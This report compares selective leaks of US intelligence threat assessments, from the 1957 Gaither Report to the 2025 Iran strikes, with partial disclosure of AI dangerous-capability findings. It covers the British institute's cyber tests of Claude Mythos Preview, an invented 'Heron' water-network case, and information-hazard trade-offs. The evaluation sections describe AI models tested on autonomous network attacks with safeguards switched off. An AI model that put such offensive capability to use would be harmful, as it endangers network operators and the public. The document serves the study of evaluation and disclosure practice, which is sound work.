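# Selective leaks of threat assessments and disclosure rules for dangerous-capability findings

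## What is a threat assessment, and how does part of one become public?

A threat assessment is an intelligence or security body's judgment of what an adversary, an event or a technology can do, along with how sure the body is of that judgment. Governments rely on these assessments when deciding on sanctions, defences and sometimes wars. AI companies and government institutes now produce something similar called a dangerous-capability finding, which is a result showing that an AI system can or cannot do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. The public can rarely check either one, because intelligence agencies keep their sources secret and AI testers often use private versions of a model and unpublished questions. Outsiders' beliefs about a danger therefore depend heavily on which part of the work reaches them, and when.

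### The parts of an intelligence estimate

In the United States, the most formal threat assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, produces it for the president, senior officials and Congress. Most NIEs stay classified, but the main conclusions of the November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme are public. In *CIA Support to Policymakers*, Treverton (2013) reconstructed how the agencies put that estimate together.

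Work starts with terms of reference, which set the questions, the drafters and the timetable. One or more analysts write a draft. The agencies that collect the raw material (from spies, intercepted messages and satellite images) then assess the strengths and weaknesses of the sources behind the critical judgments. The council made this step compulsory after its 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons proved badly wrong. Representatives of the agencies then go through the text line by line. For the Iran estimate, they did this in several rounds, each lasting several days, before the heads of the agencies met to approve the result. The full estimate had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes. The public got about three pages of key judgments, which are the main conclusions listed at the start of an estimate, along with a note on scope and an explanation of the vocabulary.

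Analysts grade a judgment by likelihood and by confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to all US analysts, sets a seven-step scale in which "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" 55 to 80%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. Confidence describes the evidence for the judgment. By the 2007 definitions, high confidence generally rests on high-quality information or on a question that allows a solid answer, though the judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful or fragmentary, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources. An analyst who has heard of a coming invasion from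 one questionable informant might judge it likely, with low confidence.

People often confuse confidence levels with likelihoods. In 2007 even the US intelligence agencies combined the two, writing that they had low confidence that Iran had probably imported some weapons-usable material. The 2015 directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But in a paper from about 2019, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, found that agencies still defined the confidence levels differently and that the officials who receive the assessments struggled to tell what a level meant. Newspaper readers who see only half a sentence of an assessment are in a worse position to interpret it than those officials.

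Agencies that disagree can by law put their own view in the text or in a footnote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress. Most agencies thought Iran could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015, but the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013. Such disagreements can matter a great deal. The 2002 judgment that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme relied on aluminium tubes that most but not all agencies took to be for enriching uranium. The tubes were the subject of a press leak that September.

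An estimate also reflects only the information available by a certain date, which for the one on Iran was 31 October 2007. A nearly final draft in June had repeated the 2005 judgment that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. The council reopened the work after new information arrived, and by November the leading judgment was that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. Anyone who leaked the June draft would have accurately reported a judgment that the agencies dropped five months later.

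### The parts of a capability evaluation

Testers of AI systems start from a threat, which describes who might use the model to do what harm. They turn it into a task, fix the test conditions, record a score, compare the score with a threshold and draw a conclusion. The test conditions cover what the system can use, such as tools, source code and human help, and whether its safeguards are on. The threshold is the result that would count as showing the dangerous ability, or as ruling it out, and testers ideally set it beforehand.

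Most of these parts appear in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, published in April 2026. The threat was an attack on a company's network. The task was a simulation called The Last Ones, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

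The testers explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about industrial systems. The institute named no threshold, but concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had gained access to them. The institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended networks.

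The "3 out of 10" result is also subject to chance, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, a group of government AI institutes, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Results also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3.

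Many published evaluations give the reader much less than this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, complain that companies often omit basic facts about method. Some have published results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be once somebody got round them. The standard also calls for companies to report how long staff had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreement about what the results meant, both of which an intelligence officer would recognise.

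Companies often give outside testers limited access, limited information and little time, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) documents. In 2025, two outside groups had less than a week with one Anthropic model. Testers working under these limits can miss an ability the model has, or overstate one.

US intelligence analysts have a common directive, though they apply it unevenly. For AI tests, consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) starts from the related problem that readers cannot reliably identify what a report leaves out. The project's monitoring tool covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models.

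### One finding on its way to a headline

In an invented case, a government laboratory tests a model called Heron in March on a replica of a small water company's network. The testers switch off the model's safeguards and give it a map of the network, which nobody is defending. Heron reaches the pump controls in 4 of 20 runs, but it fails every time on replicas of a hospital's and a bank's networks. In May an intelligence agency uses the result in a threat assessment, and the result spreads from there.

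| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test report, March | With a network map, no safeguards and no defenders, Heron reached the pump controls in 4 of 20 runs. It failed on the hospital and the bank. | Nothing yet |
| Threat assessment, May | Heron could probably help a moderately skilled group to disrupt a small, undefended water company. We have low confidence in this, because it rests on one simulation. One agency disagrees: without the map, it thinks, the group would fail. | The other results and the number of runs |
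| Key judgments, May | Heron could probably help a moderately skilled group to disrupt a small water company. We have low confidence in this. | The dissent and the remaining test conditions |
| Closed briefing, June | Heron could probably disrupt a water company. | The confidence level and the human attackers |
| Remark to a reporter, August | They told us it can take down a water company. | "Probably" |
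| Headline, August | AI can cut off water supply, secret report finds | The date, and any sense of scale |

Nobody in this chain has lied, and most had a decent reason for leaving details out. Key judgments are short so that busy people will read them, and the briefer had ten minutes. But a reader of the headline can't tell that the test dates from March, and by August the developer may have withdrawn Heron or replaced it with something stronger.

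Omissions can just as easily make a danger sound smaller. A spokesman for Heron's developer could truthfully announce that the model had failed to break into a hospital and a bank. Omissions also had this effect in 2007. The key judgments opened with the finding that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. A footnote explained that "programme" excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment work, and a second clause added that Iran was at least keeping the option of a weapon open. Treverton found that both were overlooked in the furor, although the civil programme was the main target of US policy.

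Official summaries can lose nuance as well. Warner (2019) notes in *Politicization and Advantage* that the unclassified white paper on Iraq's weapons, issued by the US government in October 2002, lacked much of the nuance of the classified estimate. Limited space only partly excuses such omissions. When the British results on Mythos came out, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* mentioned the controlled setting only in the body of the article, but The Decoder included the qualifier "weakly defended" in its headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

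### Four routes to the public

In an unauthorised leak, somebody with access passes on part of a finding without permission. The leaker usually chooses which part to share and knows more about the rest than the reporter does. The reference publisher Salem Press lists ego, grudges and a wish to please journalists among leakers' motives.

An authorised disclosure is a release that those in charge have approved. They may make it openly or pass it quietly to a reporter, in which case outsiders can't tell it from a leak. According to Salem Press, many apparent leaks are authorised, and officials use anonymity to shape opinion, release bad news without taking the blame, or test a policy before announcing it. The distinction matters because people who can authorise the release of one part of an assessment can usually authorise more, so it is fair to ask them for the rest.

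Accidental exposure occurs when, for example, someone leaves a file on an open server or redacts a document in a way that a reader can undo. No one has picked the contents to make a point, but they may well be a draft, with the risk that the June 2007 text on Iran illustrates.

A second-hand account comes from someone who attended a briefing and describes it afterwards, so the public gets one listener's memory of what an official said, not a document. In 1969 Senator J. William Fulbright remarked at a Senate hearing that what the head of the CIA had told him in closed session about new Soviet missiles did not sound like what the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had been saying. According to Warner, Laird could not refute the charge without declassifying the estimate, which would have exposed sensitive sources and methods.

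Laird's difficulty is common when a finished report stays secret. Withholding the report protects its details, but it also deprives officials of the best way to correct a false or lopsided version. Officials nearly faced the same difficulty with the Iran estimate. On 27 November 2007 the heads of the agencies decided against publishing even the key judgments. President George W. Bush overruled them, hoping to shape the news with the facts, and the judgments came out on 3 December. His vice-president, Dick Cheney, said "everything leaks" when explaining the decision.

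Treverton thinks Cheney was probably right, and that if the opening clause alone had leaked, the government would have had trouble explaining it. But the late reversal also caused a problem, because the drafters had written for senior officials who knew the subject and had not supplied the context that everyone else needed. Treverton advises writing key judgments on the assumption that they will become public.

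### Information hazard

There is a serious case for secrecy, although secrecy can also hide embarrassment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied terms for that case in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Several of the types he listed apply to threat findings. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because showing that something is possible can be enough to start a capable person working on it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public, which saves an attacker from having to search for it. In the Heron case, the exact instructions given to the model would be a data hazard. Even a vague leak could do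 harm, because the news that a model had reached the pump controls could be an idea hazard, and a run of stories about water companies would draw attention to them as targets.

Bostrom did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, and he also gave reasons to be cautious about restricting information. Clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. Restrictions have often served special interests. And when the danger comes from people having only part of the information, the best response may be to provide more.

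In every such case, readers need details to judge the claim, but some of those details help attackers. The AAIMES Network recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous test data and techniques that defeat safeguards. It also recommends giving fuller versions to developers and trusted public bodies. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company leave out hazardous details if it showed them to an independent body and published that body's statement. Under either approach, the public must rely on someone else's account of the withheld details.

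Most of the details lost between Heron's testers and the headline (the confidence level, the dissent, the date, the number of runs, the absence of defenders) would have been of little use to an attacker, so there was little security reason to leave them out. The harder decisions are about details that help both attackers and readers trying to judge the finding. Heron's failures at the hospital and the bank show how limited the model is, but they could also help a criminal avoid unpromising targets. Similarly, in intelligence work, a full description of a source is the best guide to the worth of a judgment, but it may be enough for the other side to find the source.

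## What happened when intelligence assessments leaked early?

Part of a secret US assessment has often reached the public long before the rest. In the five cases below, enough has since become public to compare the early part with the full assessment, or at least with what officials later admitted. Some of the early disclosures were authorised. In 2003 a senior official gave parts of an estimate to a reporter on the president's authority, and in 2007 the government published the key judgments itself.

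### The Gaither Report and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower's science advisers set up a panel to study how the country could protect civilians from nuclear attack. Its report, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, went to the president on 7 November, about a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted it in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). The panel judged that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, when Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) might be able to destroy Strategic Air Command's bombers, on which American retaliation depended, before they took off. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than a year's defence budget, on missiles, air defence and fallout shelters.

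Other passages were less alarming. The panel wrote that the United States could already make a decisive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that once its bombers were on proper alert, it could do so even after a surprise attack. The panel thought this might be the best time to negotiate. It also wrote that the country had the resources to outdo the Soviet Union in production and defence. It admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and that none of its figures for Soviet forces could be exact, but it thought the general picture was well established.

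Only people with a need to know received copies of the report, according to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*. On 20 December, the Washington Post published an account of it by its reporter Chalmers Roberts. He gave most of the recommendations, but he opened by describing the United States as in the gravest danger in its history and on course to become a second-class power. Four days later, Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, compared the report with what he had told senators behind closed doors in November. He found that the senators had already heard nearly everything significant in it about Soviet capabilities, and in more detail. They had not heard the panel's comparisons of American and Soviet strength or its timetable of coming danger. These were the panel's own conclusions and the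 most alarming part of the report.

The New Zealand newspaper Press (1957) reported the reply of Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, that certain published claims were not in the report and were "just the opposite" of what it contained. If he meant the claim about a slide to second-class status, he was right to object. But the panel had also written that the risk would be unacceptable unless the country acted at once, so anyone who took Hagerty's reply as a denial of the whole story would have been wrongly reassured.

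Early in January 1958 the National Security Council discussed whether to publish a summary of the report. Vice-President Richard Nixon argued that the press accounts were far worse than the report itself and that most of the recommendations had already appeared in the Post. His only worry was that the timetable might frighten allies. Robert Cutler, who ran the council's business, fiercely opposed any written summary, even a censored one. The report stayed secret for fifteen years. Gwertzman (1973) reported in *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S* that a review board then overruled the council to release it, with one passage still withheld.

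The numbers in the argument over a "missile gap" came mainly from intelligence estimates. In November 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of documents and essays, the journalist Fred Kaplan argues that no solid evidence supported the figure of 500. Air Force analysts had earlier forecast about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, and when the bombers failed to appear, they used the same number for missiles.

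Further leaks came from people with something to gain. In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, a Democrat who wanted to be president, took him to see Dulles. The CIA had counted six ICBM tests. An interagency committee looked for more and found none, and it suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier objected that nobody could have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960, as estimated, after only six tests. He was right that the count and the estimate could not both be correct, but the error was in the estimate.

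Eisenhower could not say how he knew better, because his evidence came from a radar in Turkey and from the U-2, a spy plane he had kept secret from Congress. Symington and most of his allies heard only the Air Force's figures, which were higher than any others except those of Strategic Air Command's own intelligence staff. They did not know that by early 1960 the Army and Navy expected far fewer missiles. Analysts at RAND, a research institute funded by the Air Force, were no better informed, because the CIA stopped sending estimates to contractors after 1958.

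The estimate that the agencies approved in February 1960 projected how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have on launchers. Bird and Bird reprint its figures beside the number of launchers that analysts later concluded the Soviet Union had.

| Date | Most agencies' projection | Air Force projection | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
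| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The missile gap became a theme of John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign in 1960. Eisenhower had done little with the Gaither panel's advice beyond raising defence spending slightly, but Kennedy obtained more money for strategic weapons, including many that the panel had wanted. Bird and Bird also credit leaks to the opposition with pushing the government to find out the truth, first through the U-2 and then through satellites. Their argument fits the satellites better, because the U-2 had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956, while Eisenhower approved the CIA's satellite programme in February 1958.

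Satellite photographs and information from a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, settled whether the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, leaked the gist of the new estimate, telling readers that the maximum had fallen from about 200 to well under 50.

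Publishing everything in 1957 would not have prevented the error, because the agencies agreed at the time on the figure of 500. Publishing everything in 1960 would have helped more, because the Army and Navy forecasts would have shown voters how much the experts disagreed.

### The aluminium tubes and the Iraq estimate, 2002 and 2003

In the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, from the start of October 2002, most agencies judged that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. They pointed to its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, supposedly for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The Energy Department, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and also doubted that the programme had restarted. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008)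 recounts that the bureau also dissented from a claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa.

The public first heard about the tubes on 8 September, when the New York Times, citing administration officials, reported that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of them for centrifuges. Vice-President Dick Cheney pointed to the story on television that morning as evidence of Iraq's intentions. Viewers might have taken it as independent confirmation, although the information came from his own administration. Analysts had been arguing about the tubes for more than a year. Later in September the Washington Post reported, on an inside page, that some experts doubted the centrifuge theory.

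Congress requested the estimate only that month. On 4 October, a week before Congress authorised the use of force, the CIA issued a public white paper, which officials presented as the estimate with its secrets removed. The paper acknowledged that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not identify them as the government's own centrifuge experts.

Prados, a historian at the National Security Archive, which obtains declassified records, compared the white paper with a draft from July. The draft already contained the same illustrations and much of the same argument, so the paper could hardly have begun as a summary of an estimate that nobody had yet requested. Every change he found added or sharpened a charge against Iraq, and the changes closely followed comments from the Pentagon's policy office. He concludes that the intelligence was politicised. Two official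 inquiries concluded that it was not, though he argues that their own evidence suggested it was. Whichever side is right, the dates show that the government was preparing its public case at least two months before the story about the tubes.

After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and not restarted it. The tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. Many Americans went on believing that inspectors had found weapons of mass destruction, and psychologists have since tested this pattern in experiments.

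A second partial disclosure of the same estimate came in July 2003. Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador whom the CIA had sent to Niger in 2002, publicly accused the administration of twisting the evidence on uranium. On 8 July Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, passed parts of the classified estimate to Judith Miller of the New York Times, one of the two reporters on the original tubes story. Libby later testified that President George W. Bush had authorised the disclosure through Cheney. The White House announced the material's declassification ten days after the disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Does Not Deny Leak Claims*.

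The pages published on 18 July included the State Department's dissents. For ten days before that, one reporter had the administration's selection, while the administration's critics had no document they could use to respond. When the arrangement became public in 2006, White House press secretary Scott McClellan said the release had served the public interest by answering false accusations. He distinguished it from leaks that endanger national security.

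The administration was slower to release material that did not help its case. In 2004 it refused to give Democratic senators a one-page summary of the estimate written for the president. The senators argued that the page contained nothing sensitive that the government had not already published. According to a presidential commission, the page showed that some agencies thought the tubes were "more likely" for conventional weapons. The Los Angeles Times noted that this was a caveat about one of the leading arguments for the war.

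### The terrorism estimate, 2006

In April 2006, US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of trends in global terrorism. They judged that the war in Iraq had become a "cause célèbre" for jihadists and was helping recruit supporters worldwide. They also judged that counterterrorism had seriously damaged al-Qaeda's leadership, and that fewer fighters would carry on if jihadists left Iraq looking defeated.

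The New York Times and other newspapers, citing anonymous officials, reported the judgment about Iraq on the weekend of 23 and 24 September, six weeks before congressional elections. PBS NewsHour's *President Bush Declassifies Part of Leaked Intelligence Report* records a press conference two days later, at which Bush said that someone had leaked the estimate for political purposes. He noted that analysts had stopped gathering evidence at the end of February. He called it naive to think that attacking the country's enemies made Americans less safe, and he promised to declassify the key judgments so that people could read them.

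The findings came out that evening. Bush's opponents quoted the sentences about recruitment, and his supporters quoted the one about what would follow a jihadist defeat, which the first reports had left out. Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, complained that the findings were only a limited part of the document and asked for everything in it about Iraq. He expected the rest to strengthen the case for changing course, but the public could not check because most of it stayed classified.

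The published judgments confirmed the leak's central claim, and later events fit them reasonably well. In July 2007 another estimate found that al-Qaeda had rebuilt important parts of its ability to attack the United States, and the group's Iraqi branch eventually became Islamic State. Neither development proves that the invasion increased terrorism overall, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

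The Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. Voters had been turning against the war for well over a year, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of one leak.

### The Iran estimate, 2007

The 2007 estimate on Iran differs from the other cases because the government openly released the partial version. Of the key judgments, most readers remembered only the opening sentence, about Iran halting its weapons programme in 2003.

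KPBS's *Iran NIE Reopens Intelligence Debate*, published the following month, described another conclusion as buried deep in the full estimate, namely that Iran had earlier been working on a bomb and still had some elements of a weapons programme. "Buried" is slightly unfair, since the finding that Iran had halted its programme implied that one had existed, and the released judgments also referred to the earlier work. But the supporting detail stayed secret, and the order of the text signalled to readers what to treat as news.

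The former CIA analyst Paul Pillar, who had helped write many estimates, told KPBS that agencies negotiate hard over the order of their judgments, especially the first sentence. He suggested that after the criticism over Iraq, the drafters might have shaped the estimate to remove a military attack as an option. But an official involved in the work said the agencies put the change first simply because credible new information had altered an important judgment.

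Critics of Iran were furious. An anonymous long-time aide to Cheney accused the estimate's drafters of undercutting the administration. Bush called the drafters sincere but said he believed Iran wanted a weapon and was using a civilian programme to learn how to make one. He wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had tied his hands on military action. The diplomatic effect is less clear. The UN Security Council imposed further sanctions on Iran in March 2008, though without the estimate they might have been tougher or come sooner.

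The opening sentence has proved fairly accurate. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. Some activities continued until 2009, and the agency found no credible sign of any after that. Meanwhile, Iran kept enriching uranium, which the opening sentence did not cover.

### The strikes on Iran, 2025

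On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Within hours, President Donald Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated them. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) produced a first damage assessment within a day. Its analysts thought the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than six months. They also thought the bombs had sealed the entrances to two sites without collapsing the underground buildings, and that Iran had moved much of its enriched uranium beforehand. The analysts had low confidence in these findings and had not coordinated them with other agencies, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. The article drew on press accounts because nobody had published the assessment.

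CNN, the New York Times and others reported the assessment on 24 June, citing anonymous sources. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called it "flat-out wrong", and the FBI began looking for the leaker. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that new intelligence from a historically reliable source showed that Iran would need years to rebuild several destroyed facilities. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said much the same about all three sites. The White House also quoted the head of the Israeli armed forces and an Iranian government spokesman to support its account.

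These statements were also partial disclosures, because Ratcliffe and Gabbard gave conclusions without the underlying assessments or a confidence level. They also answered a different question from the DIA's. Just Security pointed out that Iran might need years to rebuild the sites but only months to get back to where it had been, because it did not need all three sites to make a bomb. People argued publicly as if "months" and "years" were conflicting answers, though both could have been right.

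Klon Kitchen, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, objected to the leak itself. In The Dispatch's *The Hidden Cost of Intelligence Leaks*, he argued that analysts use a low-confidence label to be honest about how little they know so soon after an attack. In his view, once such an assessment leaks, readers treat it as a failure or use it against the president. Analysts then have a reason to wait until they are surer, which deprives officials of early warnings. He also thought that analysts still working on the question feel pressure to confirm the official line or find overwhelming proof against it. Kitchen conceded that some reporters mentioned the uncertainty, but said many then wrote as though the finding had undermined Trump.

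Just Security argued that the official response was more dangerous than the leak. The administration had delayed briefings to Congress, and after the leak it planned to share less intelligence with lawmakers. After senators received a classified briefing, Democrat Chris Murphy said the setback still appeared to be a handful of months. He and Kitchen could both be right, since the leak may have harmed the analysts while giving the public a more accurate picture than the president had given.

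On 2 July the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at one to two years, which was longer than the DIA's first figure but too short to mean that the programme had been obliterated. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the head of the DIA. For the rest of 2025 IAEA inspectors could not examine the bombed enrichment sites or account for the highly enriched uranium. Renewed war in 2026 has made the effect of the June strikes even harder to isolate.

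### Which disclosures misled, and which corrected?

A leak can accurately report a document and still be false, because the document may be wrong. The Air Force's missile figures, for example, were real Air Force estimates that turned out to be wrong. Judging whether a disclosure misled people therefore requires comparing it with both the full assessment and the facts established later.

The September 2002 story about the tubes gave only one side of a dispute inside the government, and that side was mistaken. Libby's disclosure in 2003 was just as one-sided and less excusable, because by then the dissents were in the same document as the claims he disclosed. The leaks about Soviet missiles in 1958 and 1960 were also misleading, partly because of flaws in the estimates themselves. Roberts's account of the Gaither Report was more faithful to the report than Hagerty acknowledged. It gave the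 recommendations accurately but exaggerated the report's already urgent tone.

Alsop's 1961 column corrected a false belief he had helped create. The 2006 leak also corrected an official claim, by revealing that the government's own analysts thought the war in Iraq was helping terrorists recruit while the president was presenting it as a defence against them. The first reports left out the qualification about a jihadist defeat, but Bush supplied it within days by declassifying part of the assessment.

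The 2025 leak counts as a correction only because it showed that the government did not know the programme was finished, which was enough to undercut the president's claim. The leaked assessment was low-confidence, so it could not establish that the delay was under six months. The 2007 release was accurate about weapons work but misleading about the wider danger, at least for readers who stopped after the first sentence.

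These cases don't show how much difference the disclosures made. Nobody can observe the same debate without the leak, and in every case something larger was happening at the same time. Sputnik had frightened Americans before Roberts wrote anything, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was boasting about his missiles in public. The July 2002 draft suggests that the campaign for war in Iraq would have gone ahead without the tubes, though perhaps with a weaker argument. The record can show only what people said after a disclosure, who quoted it, and whether a policy was already under way. Five famous cases are also a poor sample, because people are less likely to remember a leak that changed nothing or that officials quietly corrected.

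### Two rules drawn from the failures

After Iraq, Congress required common standards for intelligence analysis, and the director of national intelligence issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, the 2015 *Analytic Standards*, also contains the scale of likelihood. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from their own assumptions, and explain what makes them uncertain, such as old reporting or a gap in what they know. They must also say how a judgment differs from earlier ones and report significant disagreements between agencies. An assessment of the tubes that met these standards would have included the Energy Department's disagreement and the reasons for it.

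The directive applies to the analysts who write an assessment, but not to a politician who summarises it or an official who leaks a sentence of it. It may even make selective quotation easier, because it bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A reporter who quotes the sentence containing "likely" will usually leave out the confidence level, although the separation helps a careful reader of the whole page. Drafters who expect a leak could put the confidence level in the next sentence and repeat it in the key judgments.

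In September 2002 Tony Blair's government deliberately published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, written within the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers. Prados found that this dossier, too, had become more sombre between a June draft and the final version. After the invasion the government asked Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, to review the intelligence, and his committee reported in July 2004.

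The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion, but it did find that the dossier had left out the committee's warnings about how thin the intelligence was, so readers could think the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. The best-known example was the claim that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Analysts believed this referred to battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not say so, and some newspapers took it to mean missiles that could reach British bases in Cyprus. Butler concluded that the dossier should not have included the claim without stating what it was thought to refer to.

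His committee asked governments that use intelligence in public argument to explain the limits of the material and to draw a clearer line between assessment and advocacy. It also thought the government had strained the Joint Intelligence Committee's neutrality by making it the author of a document meant to support a policy. On this view, ministers may argue for a war but should do so in their own names, and analysts' judgments should be published with their caveats.

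## What happened when findings about Claude Mythos came out in pieces?

Findings about Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable hacking model, also reached the public in pieces. In March 2026 the company accidentally exposed draft announcements of the model, twelve days before it released a full account. In June a senator repeated what a general had told him in private about a test on secret government systems.

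### The exposed drafts

Anthropic runs its blog on an outside company's software, which makes every uploaded file public unless the user changes a setting, and nobody had changed it. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that two security researchers had found the exposed files. One of them, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, counted close to 3,000 unpublished items. Most of those that looked like blog material were leftover images, banners and logos, but the store also held plans for a private retreat for European chief executives. Anthropic blamed human error and closed the store to searches after Fortune contacted it. In a companion article, Nolan (2026) called the exposure an apparent security lapse. It happened when Anthropic was about to warn the public about cybersecurity.

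One of the items was a draft blog post about the new model, already laid out as a web page. Anthropic wrote that the model scored dramatically higher than Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It expected a wave of later models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond, so it planned to let defenders use the new model first. The model was also expensive to run and not ready for general release.

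Nolan quoted the draft at length, so readers could check her paraphrases. Two went slightly further than the quotations. She wrote that Anthropic believed the model posed "unprecedented" risks, but that word appears in none of the passages she quoted. After quoting the sentence about the coming wave, she explained that Anthropic was worried about hackers using this model for large-scale attacks. That sentence was about the models that would come after it, although Anthropic wrote elsewhere in the draft that it wanted to understand this model's own near-term risks.

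Anthropic's spokesperson described the model more blandly than the draft had, calling it "a step change" with meaningful advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. The spokesperson said that starting with a small group of customers was standard practice in the industry, while the draft gave the model's danger as the reason. Nothing that Fortune printed from the draft or the statement included a test score or explained how anyone had tested the model.

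On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected companies and other organisations use the model to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's claims were now much more specific. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. It had also chained several flaws into a single attack.

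Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and, unlike past models, write the exploits for them. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is working code that uses the flaw to get in. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), which quoted him, also reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for limited release. If so, Mythos Preview was unlikely to stay "far ahead of any other AI model" for long.

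The British AI Security Institute was more measured, calling Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. It found the clearest gains in simulated attacks with many steps, and only "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges, which are shorter hacking puzzles. *Mythos*, a blog post from the security company Truesec, accepted the institute's caveat about well-defended networks but pointed out that no model could have completed such an attack a year earlier.

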